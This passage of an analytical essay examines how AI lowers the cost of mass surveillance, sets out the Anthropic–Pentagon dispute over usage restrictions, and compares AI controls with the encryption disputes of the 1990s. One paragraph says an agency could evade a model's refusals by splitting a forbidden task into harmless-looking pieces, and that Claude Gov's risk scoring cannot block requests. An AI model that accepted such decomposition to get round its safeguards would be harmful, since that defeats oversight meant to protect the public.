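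Their estimates cover only the cost of obtaining a person's location. They leave out the cost of equipment and the cost of reviewing the data afterwards, and the cost of review is the one that AI changes.

### The labour that AI removes

Suppose an analyst needs two hours to go through 28 days of one person's records, which costs $100 at the FBI rate, and a model can do it for ten cents. The two hours and the ten cents are invented, as is the price of bulk data in the last row of the table. The other collection costs come from Bankston and Soltani.

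| Method | Collecting 28 days of data | Reading it | Total per person | For a million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars, human analyst | $184,800 | $100 | $184,900 | $185 billion |
| GPS device, human analyst | $240 | $100 | $340 | $340 million |
| Cheapest phone company, human analyst | $30 | $100 | $130 | $130 million |
| Cheapest phone company, AI | $30 | $0.10 | $30.10 | $30 million |
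| Data bought in bulk, AI | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 | $200,000 |

When five cars have to follow the target, analysts' reading is a small part of the cost of surveillance. When a phone company does the tracking, reading makes up more than three quarters of the cost. An agency watching a million people this way would need over 9,000 full-time analysts, and few agencies could hire that many without anyone noticing. In this example, AI cuts the cost of reading a thousandfold. Even if the invented figures are wrong by a factor of fifty, the drop would still exceed the tenfold threshold.

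Bankston and Soltani limited their rule to location tracking, though they hoped it would help with other techniques. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* makes a similar argument about the control rooms where American police use AI to look through camera footage. It concludes from *Jones* and a later Supreme Court case that this practice is also a search under the Fourth Amendment. American courts have not settled the question.

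Mass analysis is a poor way to find rare criminals, even with an accurate model. Suppose 100 people in a million are planning violence, and a model correctly classifies 99% of both dangerous and harmless people. It would find 99 of the 100 but also flag 9,999 harmless people, so only about 1% of those flagged would be dangerous. Mass analysis works much better for a government that wants to know who attended a protest, because there are many such people and the government would not mind a few mistakes.

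### Joined records and sorted people

In *The Surveillant Assemblage* (2000), the sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson argued that modern surveillance has no central observer. Separate systems, such as a shop's loyalty card and a city's traffic cameras, each record some information about a person. Others later combine these records into a "data double", a profile that institutions treat as the person. If they are right, surveillance will grow as people connect records made for other purposes, even if nobody plans that growth.

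The American trade in personal data fits this prediction well. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), a March court filing by two civil liberties groups, describes how a company called X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their phone apps. The apps, which included a weather service and a Muslim prayer app, sent users' locations to X-Mode, which sold the data to American military customers. Parts of the Pentagon have also bought records that can reveal which websites Americans visit. Since 2018, police have generally needed a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company, but no statute stops an agency from buying similar data from a broker.

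The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency bought location data from American phones for at least two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data, which the agency had granted five times, according to its 2021 memo. The agency did restrain itself, but it could change the approval rule at any time. Such data often comes without names, but a language model can help identify a phone's owner by matching the phone's movements with other records. It can also read social media posts alongside a list of coordinates, work that used to require an analyst.

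In *Surveillance as Social Sorting* (2003), the sociologist David Lyon argued that surveillance sorts people into categories of worth or risk, and that these categories affect who gets a loan or a visa and who is searched at the border. On this view the harm falls unevenly, so people who say they have nothing to hide may be safe themselves while people in another category are harmed. American border officers use a program that analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for them to stop. The State Department uses AI to search online posts for people with alleged terrorist sympathies, and press reports in 2025 linked this to a plan to revoke foreign students' visas.

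These examples come from the ACLU and CDT, which were arguing for limits on surveillance and relied heavily on news reports. Many of the programmes they describe probably use older forms of AI. There is firmer evidence that agencies use language models for some analysis. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon has had a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms let these customers use it to analyse foreign intelligence. None of this evidence shows an American agency using a language model to analyse the population at large.

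The evidence from China is also suggestive but incomplete. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned a user, apparently connected to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built the system.

### How people behave when someone may be watching

Surveillance can affect people even if nobody opens their files. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Michel Foucault used the panopticon to make this argument. The panopticon is a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century, with cells in a ring around a central tower. Guards in the tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners cannot see whether anyone is there, so they have to behave as if someone always is. Foucault thought schools, factories and hospitals worked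 in a similar way. His account predicts that people will change their conduct when they learn that they could be watched, even if the chance is tiny.

Jonathon Penney tested a version of this prediction in *Chilling Effects* (2016). In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked about the NSA's mass surveillance. Penney chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security had drawn up to monitor social media. He compared their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising before the disclosures, but they fell by almost 30% immediately afterward and continued to decline. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar change.

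Penney could not see who had stopped reading or why. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 must have sent many people to articles on terrorism, and some of that interest would have faded by June anyway. The comparison groups only partly account for this, because the bombing would not have affected them much. Fading interest is a weaker explanation for the decline that continued over the following year. Even so, page views can show that fewer people read the articles, but not how many learned less about a public question or kept quiet about it.

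If Penney is right, people changed what they read at a time when the NSA had far too few staff to look at them all. AI might then make little difference to people who already assume they are being watched. It should matter more to people who have relied on the government being unable to check everyone, once they realise that a model can read everyone's records. A government could avoid the chilling effect by keeping its surveillance secret, but then nobody could challenge it.

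### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, offers some of the best evidence that AI helps governments suppress protest. The paper matches about 9,000 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. After unrest in their area, local authorities bought more facial recognition AI and high-resolution cameras.

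Places where the police buy more AI may also differ in other ways, so simply comparing their levels of unrest would prove little. The economists therefore compared how unrest responded to the weather. Protests are more common in some weather conditions because people are more willing to go outside. Where the authorities had bought more facial recognition, the same favourable weather led to less unrest. This is good evidence of an effect, although places that buy AI may also improve their policing in other ways, and records of unrest based on news reports will miss events that censors hide.

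The study also found a feedback loop that could entrench power. Companies that won these contracts went on to produce more software, including commercial products, and were more likely to export. Unrest led the government to spend money that strengthened the firms supplying its police, and better products from those firms could make later unrest less likely.

These results concern facial recognition systems that the police bought before 2020. Such a system can identify someone at a protest, but it cannot read her messages to find out who invited her. A language model can do that if the police have the messages, so it may be more useful for repression. Nobody has yet measured the effect of language models on unrest in a comparable way. The results also come from a country without independent courts or competitive elections, and the same cameras might do less to suppress protest where a judge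 could exclude the evidence.

### Watching the powerful in return

The writer David Brin thinks trying to keep surveillance technology from the authorities is futile. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those at police headquarters. Brin prefers the second city, and proposes that citizens accept a loss of privacy in return for the power to watch officials and the rich. He thinks privacy laws mostly protect people who can afford to hide things.

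Bruce Schneier replied in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that equal information does not give people equal power. If a police officer demands to see a citizen's identity papers, the citizen gains little by seeing the officer's. The officer can use the information to make an arrest, but the citizen can at most complain. Schneier concluded that forced openness helps liberty when it applies to governments and harms it when it applies to individuals.

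Brin answered that free countries have long restrained powerful people by exposing what they do. A teenager's video of George Floyd's death in 2020 supports both writers. Without it, the first police account, which described a medical incident, might have stood. But information about the powerful is useful to citizens when some institution will act on it, and the video led to a conviction only because prosecutors and a jury had power over the officer.

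Giving everyone the same analytic AI would help small organizations, which have long lacked the staff to read large collections of documents. In 2016, after about a year of work, more than 370 journalists published stories from the Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million documents about offshore companies. A model could do much of that reading in days, so a local newspaper could investigate a leak that once needed an international team.

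Mark Andrejevic's *The Big Data Divide* (2014) distinguishes people who can collect and analyse data on a large scale from those whom the data describes. A person who obtains her own file still cannot see the millions of others needed to interpret it. On his account, better software for the public would leave the divide largely in place, because the public would still lack the records.

A simple model suggests that giving a state agency and a newspaper the same AI tools could widen the gap between what each can learn. In this model, an organisation can learn from as many files as it holds or as many as it can read, whichever is smaller. Suppose the agency holds a million files and can read 1,000 a month, while the newspaper holds 10,000 and can read 100 a month. The agency reads ten times as many as the newspaper. If AI lets both of them read everything they hold, the agency reads a hundred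 times as many. The newspaper is still far better off than before, because it can read all 10,000 of its files instead of 100 a month. To learn more after that, it needs more files, which have to come from leaks, freedom of information laws or court orders.

Judges and inspectors could use AI to check the state's records of which officials searched for which people, where today they can usually check only a sample. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that such logs only record violations after they happen, and notes that officers have used location databases to stalk former partners. A model that checked every search each night might catch an officer after the second suspicious search instead of the fiftieth. This safeguard would still depend on complete logs and on a superior willing to punish the officer.

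Access to cyber models matters more for finding spyware. Programs such as Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, take over a phone and copy its contents. In 2021 Amnesty International released a free tool that searches a phone's backups for traces of known spyware, but it takes some skill to use, and new spyware may leave traces that nobody has catalogued. A model that could reverse-engineer suspicious software might find such traces, and a journalist can apply to use one through Anthropic's Defense Access. But a journalist who fears her government may not want a company that also supplies governments to have a record of her identity and enquiries. She could run an open-weight model privately, but a spyware maker could do the same to test whether a model would detect its product.

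Schneier's objection also applies between citizens. An employer or a violent former husband could use the same tools and a broker's data to find someone in hiding. Brin's second city would be safer if everyone could view the police station's cameras and the women's shelter had no cameras.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions on military use of Claude with a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

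On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of military systems as a potential source of sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies essential to national security, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions.

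Anthropic refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but objected to domestic surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. The government may buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can automatically assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life on a massive scale.

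Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by the term. Existing law forbids intercepting everyone's calls without a warrant, so Anthropic's clause added little if that is all the term means. But it may also cover analysing data that agencies have bought. Much of that analysis is legal, and the words "all lawful uses" would have permitted it.

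At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. According to Huamani's Associated Press report *Judge* (2026), OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on March 3, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

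Anthropic won the first case on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, and it had backed away from most of it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Officials had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but held that it could not blacklist Anthropic for criticising it.

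On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a procurement law with a broader definition of risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk of anyone "manipulating" a product so that it fails to work, and that the majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. Anthropic cannot turn Claude off remotely, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot use the old version forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not because of its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, and that Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor openly enforcing restrictions the government disliked.

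On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon continues to exclude Claude, while other officials help Anthropic decide who may use its most restricted models.

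### Whether a supplier's terms can protect citizens

The Pentagon has a case even if it does not want to spy on anyone. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws, and courts interpret them, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. An aircraft maker does not decide which lawful missions its aircraft may fly. If a company can forbid lawful surveillance that it dislikes, another company could forbid a lawful investigation into its friends. Citizens would then depend on the goodwill of a private gatekeeper, and so would still be subject to domination.

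There is also a practical worry about uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product, which Thayer (2026) stresses in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration. The appeals court took this worry seriously and imagined a model shutting down during an operation. Officials were especially suspicious because an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned how a contractor used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

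These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to punish a company that said openly what it would not sell. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The argument from democracy also assumes that the elected branches have decided the question. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the digital rights group EFF complains that Congress has failed to do so, and that Americans should not have to rely on closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company. EFF sided with Anthropic in court, but it shares some of the Pentagon's criticism of private limits. It wants new privacy laws to replace those limits, while the Pentagon was content with the existing laws.

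The contract was a weak safeguard even before the dispute. Anthropic could not enforce its terms technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the scoring system cannot block a request. Training might lead a model to refuse some requests by itself. In 2025 the ordinary version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked to remove the obstacle. To avoid refusals, a determined agency could split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, as the attackers in the 2025 hacking campaign did.

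A government that wants AI for surveillance needs only one willing supplier, so refusals by companies stop it only if every capable supplier refuses. If each of three suppliers has an 80% chance of refusing, and they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.8³, or 51%. With five suppliers it is 33%. Competition lets a hospital turned away by one developer go to another, and a surveillance agency can do the same. If every American company refused, the agency could still run an open-weight model.

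Their decisions will not be independent either, now that suppliers have seen that refusal can lose them business. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Henderson warned that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat. If the appeals court's ruling stands, a supplier with similar doubts would be prudent to sign without voicing them.

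Anthropic's refusal turned a private negotiation into a public dispute, which its contract could not do, and officials had to state under questioning what they wanted and why. Voters and legislators now know that agencies can legally buy the records and that models can read them. But no court has ruled on whether the government may buy the whole population's records and use models to read them, because both court cases were about how the government treated Anthropic.

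## Arguments from the encryption disputes

Citizens can keep some things from a state by encrypting them, whatever records it buys. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. From the 1970s until 2000, the American government tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners, and for part of that time it also wanted a spare key to its own citizens' conversations. It lost most of these disputes, which people in the field call the Crypto Wars. Its opponents' arguments are natural ones to raise against restricting AI, but some apply poorly to it.

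### From munition to ordinary software

American law used to treat strong encryption as a weapon. The official list of munitions covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information" (quoted in Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). Exporters needed a licence, and in practice officials approved only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys at home and one with 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 a French computer scientist, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the weaker version in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

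In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people encryption no government was known to be able to break. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules covered software but not books, so supporters printed PGP's human-readable source code, shipped the books to Europe and scanned them back into computers there.

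The Clinton administration took a different approach in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption but let the police decrypt calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted so that only someone with both halves of the chip's key could read it. The receiving chip checked this block before decrypting anything.

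Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that the check was only 16 bits long, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could try fake blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then use the government's strong encryption with nothing in the block for the police to read. This was too slow for a phone call but not for sending a file. Blaze's method let criminals escape the surveillance that the chip was designed to allow, but it did not expose honest users' messages.

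Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip. Officials then pressed for key escrow, in which companies would hold spare keys and hand them over under a warrant. According to *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a report by fifteen security researchers, the US government gave up on escrow in 2000 under pressure from industry and the European Union. It relaxed its export controls the same year. European countries had already loosened theirs, American courts had ruled against the controls, and online shops needed strong encryption to take payments.

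Abelson and colleagues attribute the defeat of encryption controls mostly to the internet boom. If they are right, the opponents of control won partly because a growing industry supported them, so their victory is weaker evidence that their arguments were sound. The AI industry is more divided, since the leading closed developers can profit from restrictions that hurt their open-weight competitors.

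### What the police stood to lose

Governments had a serious case for access to encrypted messages. With a warrant, police can open a safe or search a house, but a warrant does not make an encrypted message readable. Officials call this loss of evidence "going dark". After the murders at the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris in January 2015, British Prime Minister David Cameron said that his country should not allow communications that the state could not read even with a warrant signed by the home secretary. FBI Director James Comey said that he wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules rather than a secret way in.

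The worst forecasts about encryption turned out to be wrong. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and possibly none. Abelson and colleagues reply that police surveillance became far more effective over the next two decades. American judges authorised 3,554 wiretaps in 2014, and police reported encryption in 25 of them and failed to get past it in four. That count probably understates the problem, because police have little reason to seek a wiretap on a service whose messages they know they can't read. The FBI, however, overstated the number of phones it could not open. It had reported nearly 7,800 in one year, but in 2018 it admitted to overcounting. The true number was apparently between 1,000 and 2,000, which is still a lot of phones that might have held evidence.

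Police have also found other ways to get at encrypted data. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but dropped the case after a contractor got into the phone. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and the messages led to more than 6,500 arrests. Many critics of spare keys prefer this kind of hacking because it is harder to use on a whole population. But it gives police a reason to want software flaws left unfixed, and to want the best AI model for finding them. So when the Crypto Wars ended, part of the conflict moved from encryption to software flaws.

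### How AI differs from encryption

Encryption protects its user's data but can't be used to break into a system. Ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files, but only after breaking in by other means. A frontier model can carry out the break-in, and it can even help to attack encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use.

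An encryption program can also be only a few lines long, and in the 1990s protesters wore T-shirts with a working one printed on them. A frontier model is far too large to print, and only its developer can run it unless somebody steals the weights.

| | Encryption program | Closed frontier model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in an attack | Hiding messages, locking stolen files | Finding and exploiting flaws | The same, some months behind the best |
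| How an outsider gets a copy | Types or downloads it | Steals the weights | Downloads it |
| What it takes to run | Any computer | A data centre | Specialised chips, owned or rented; at least 64 for Kimi K3 |
| Who can withdraw it | Nobody | The developer, at any time | Nobody, once others have the weights |

Open-weight models spread much as encryption does, but their capabilities are similar to those of closed models. Arguments about whether control can work may therefore apply to open-weight models but not to closed ones, and arguments that the technology is harmless apply to neither.

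### "Foreigners already have it"

Export controls achieve little if foreigners can get the same technology elsewhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. From its second version, PGP used a cipher developed in Switzerland. According to Sophos' *Anatomy of a logjam* (2015), American companies imported software free of the restrictions, so the rules mostly hurt the American software industry.

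The controls still had some effect. Most people use whatever encryption their browser comes with, and for several years browsers outside North America came with weak encryption. A determined spy could get PGP, but an ordinary company in Brazil often sent messages that the NSA could read. Restrictions can therefore fail to stop the people they target and still leave everyone else with weaker protection.

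For AI, the argument gets stronger as a model ages. It was false of Mythos Preview in April 2026, but open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best, so it becomes true of each model within about half a year. Amateurs don't have to buy chips to use open-weight models, because companies rent out access to them.

A good downloadable substitute also weakens the objection to restricting a model, because a testing firm that Anthropic refuses can download the same substitute a criminal can. The availability of substitutes is therefore a good reason to let old restrictions lapse, but not to release a new model on its first day.

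### "Weakened protection harms everyone"

A weakness meant only for the authorities can end up helping criminals and foreign spies. The classic evidence is two attacks discovered in 2015 that exploited encryption American companies had weakened to satisfy the export rules of the 1990s.

A browser and a website agree on an encryption method before they exchange anything private. In the 1990s the standard protocol for this included "export-grade" methods, whose public keys were limited to 512 bits. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues note in *A Messy State of the Union* (2017) that programmers were supposed to stop using these methods under a later version of the standard, but common software kept supporting them so that it could still connect to old machines. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Attack of the week* (2015) that experts believed almost no websites still offered them.

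In the FREAK attack, someone positioned between a browser and a website asked the website for an export-grade key. Several browsers had a bug that made them accept this weak key even though they had asked for a strong one. The attacker could then work out the matching private key with a few hours of rented computing. *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, a set of lecture slides by Nadia Heninger, reports that 10% of popular sites were vulnerable to FREAK. The vulnerable sites included the NSA's public website.

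Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol, so it needed no bug in the browser. When a website sent its half of a key exchange, it signed the numbers but not the name of the method, so an attacker could pass off an export-grade exchange as a normal one. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found that 8.4% of the million most popular sites with encrypted connections were vulnerable, and 92% of those used one of two 512-bit primes. Most of the work of breaking an exchange depends only on the prime. The researchers did that work once for each prime, which took a week, and could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. They also found the weakness in 14.8% of the mail servers that offered encrypted delivery.

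The government set the export limit on the assumption that only the NSA could break 512-bit keys, which may have been true in the 1990s. By 2015, 15 years after the government dropped the rule, a university team could break them.

Wiretapping systems have failed in a similar way. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, intruders used the police access built into a Vodafone telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister. Abelson and colleagues report that the NSA found security problems in every switch with built-in wiretap access that it examined. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese state hackers had broken into several telephone companies and reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. Some of those officials then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging apps, the kind of technology Comey had wanted to be able to access.

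This evidence applies less directly to access programmes. Export rules put a new weakness into the browser, whereas refusing a hospital access to Mythos leaves its software as secure as it was before. The comparison is much closer when a developer secretly weakens the product that outsiders receive, as Anthropic planned to do for some users of Fable 5. Even then, a developer can remove a limit in a closed model for every user in an afternoon, which nobody could do with millions of separately owned web servers.

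The argument against encryption backdoors applies fully to any demand for secret government access to the models or their records. Abelson and colleagues warn that a central store of keys attracts attackers, and note that Chinese hackers once broke into Google's database of surveillance targets. A developer's records of how defenders use its best cyber model would also attract attackers, since they probably describe flaws that the defenders have not yet repaired. Abelson and colleagues also ask which governments would share such access. If the United States can require it, China can do the same to any company that wants to sell there.

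### "Code is speech"

The free speech argument had its greatest success in *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. He argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraints.

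Bernstein won in the district court, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The panel's ruling covered source code, which people read, but not object code, the translated form that normally only machines read. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a final decision on the question, so it binds no other court.

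Later rulings gave code some protection but less than Bernstein had wanted. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had published a program for unlocking DVDs, because the government could regulate what the program did even though it also expressed ideas.

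Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous AI, expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write, discuss and teach the algorithms. The weights can number in the trillions, nobody discusses them one by one, and they instruct a machine, so they are closer to object code. One objection is that researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and that publishing them is the only practical way to share what they study. That might give weights some protection. Under *Junger*, a court would still consider that the same weights can be used to write exploits.

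Research papers have a much stronger claim to constitutional protection. Mark and Scher think a law classifying AI research would be presumptively unconstitutional, and that the government could defend it only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. On their analysis, a government could probably require approval before a company releases a model, but could not easily stop the company's researchers from describing how the model finds flaws.

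The free speech argument offers almost nothing to someone who wants to use Mythos. The First Amendment restrains governments, and Anthropic is free to turn away customers. The amendment might even help Anthropic refuse them, as it helped the company in one of its two cases against the Pentagon. An outsider could invoke it against the government's part in a refusal, for example if officials had kept someone off a list of approved users for criticizing them. Otherwise, the argument protects people who publish AI far better than people who want access to AI that someone else has chosen not to publish.

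### "Secrecy destroys trust in standards"

Companies and governments around the world use encryption standards that the American government publishes, so they have to trust that it has not planted a weakness. The NSA gave them good reason to doubt this when it put a back door into Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating random numbers, which the standards agency NIST withdrew in 2014. People then re-examined other standards that contained unexplained numbers.

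The most important were the NIST elliptic curves, published in 2000, which help to secure much of the web. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives their form as

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*)

where *p* is a large prime number and *b* is a constant that fixes the curve. For nearly every *b*, as far as anyone knows, breaking the encryption is hopeless. But the NSA might have known of a rare kind of weak curve and picked a *b* that produced one. To guard against this, the standard derived *b* from another number, the seed, by way of a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from a desired *b* to a seed. The NSA could still have tried seed after seed until it hit a weak curve. As Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, the agency supplied the seeds with no explanation.

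Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible for the seeds, later said he had made them from a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but could not remember the exact words. He died in 2023. That October the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a prize for finding the sentence. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, pointed out that these seeds were not the constants in the random number generator with the back door.

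Solinas produced the seeds with an ordinary random number generator, not from a sentence. He started the generator from the computer's clock and tested its output, 20 bytes at a time, until a seed gave a valid curve. For P-256, the most widely used curve, the clock read 01:52:34 universal time on August 16, 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd candidate. Claude solved the problem in under half an hour in October 2026, when an Anthropic employee gave it the problem without mentioning the story about the joke. Valsorda (2026) explains the method in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* and confirms it with his own program.

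This nearly rules out a planted weakness, because it leaves so few seeds to choose from. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda generously assumes that the NSA could have picked any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that each one produced, which gives about a billion (2³⁰) choices. Bernstein and another cryptographer, Tanja Lange, had described a possible attack that needed 2⁷⁰ choices, about a trillion times as many. Nobody knows why about half of the seeds that seem to qualify are missing from the published standards, but the allowance of 16 curves already covers this.

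It is less clear how much harm the secrecy did. Cook thinks suspicion held back adoption of the curves. Valsorda reports that practitioners had no serious concerns even before the discovery, though he believes years of speculation damaged public confidence in sound encryption. P-256 became one of the most widely used curves despite the doubts, so "destroys" is too strong a word. Still, a paragraph of explanation in 2000 would have avoided 25 years of argument. Publishing a method in advance would have been even better, although Bernstein, Lange and colleagues have shown that someone can manipulate even natural-looking choices, such as digits of pi, by trying many plausible recipes.

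Of the five arguments, this one applies best to AI. The American government has not published its standard for trusted partners, and its June export directive gave no details of the security concern. The decisions may all have been reasonable, as the seeds turned out to be, but outsiders cannot tell. Security may justify withholding the reasons for weeks, but hardly for decades. The damage could also be harder to repair, because nobody can rerun an official's judgement about which companies to trust, whereas someone could rerun the fixed procedure that produced the seeds 29 years later.

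The model that solved the puzzle was not available to the public. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, calls it an internal research version of Claude. Outsiders still benefited, because anyone with an ordinary computer can check the answer. They also benefit when a restricted model finds a flaw in shared software and the maintainers can reproduce it. But outsiders can't check a negative result this way. If a developer or an agency reports that its best model found nothing wrong with a voting machine, people without a comparable model have to trust the report. Outsiders also had no say in which mystery Anthropic investigated.

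### "People may defend themselves against the state"

Zimmermann released PGP in 1991 partly because the Senate was considering a bill that urged communications companies to let the government read their customers' messages when the law allowed it. He wanted people to have strong encryption before it became illegal. The release rested on a moral claim that people may protect their private conversations even from a lawful government, because lawful governments also abuse surveillance. In 1963, for example, Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved FBI wiretaps on Martin Luther King.

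Encryption suits this claim unusually well because it takes away some of the state's power over the people who use encryption without giving them power over anyone else. In Pettit's terms, it reduces domination and creates none, except where it shelters criminals who dominate others. A model that searches its owner's phone for spyware, or checks the code in her router, has the same effect. A model that writes exploits does not. Its user could use it against a neighbour as easily as against a secret police force, so a right to encryption is a poor basis for claiming a right to such a model.

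Someone who wants protection from the state also needs a tool she can use without the state's knowledge. PGP's users did not have to register, but Anthropic identifies everyone who uses Defense Access, and a court could order it to hand over its records. An open-weight model on a private machine protects her better from her own government, even if it is half a year behind.

The argument therefore supports a right to use AI for defence, and it gives governments a reason not to ban possession of open-weight models outright. It does not support public access to the most capable exploit-writing models. These two conclusions conflict when an open-weight model is good at both defence and attack, as Kimi K3.1 Pro is. Defenders of encryption never had to weigh a dissident's privacy against break-ins at hospitals, because encryption did not cause break-ins.

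### Wassenaar and intrusion software

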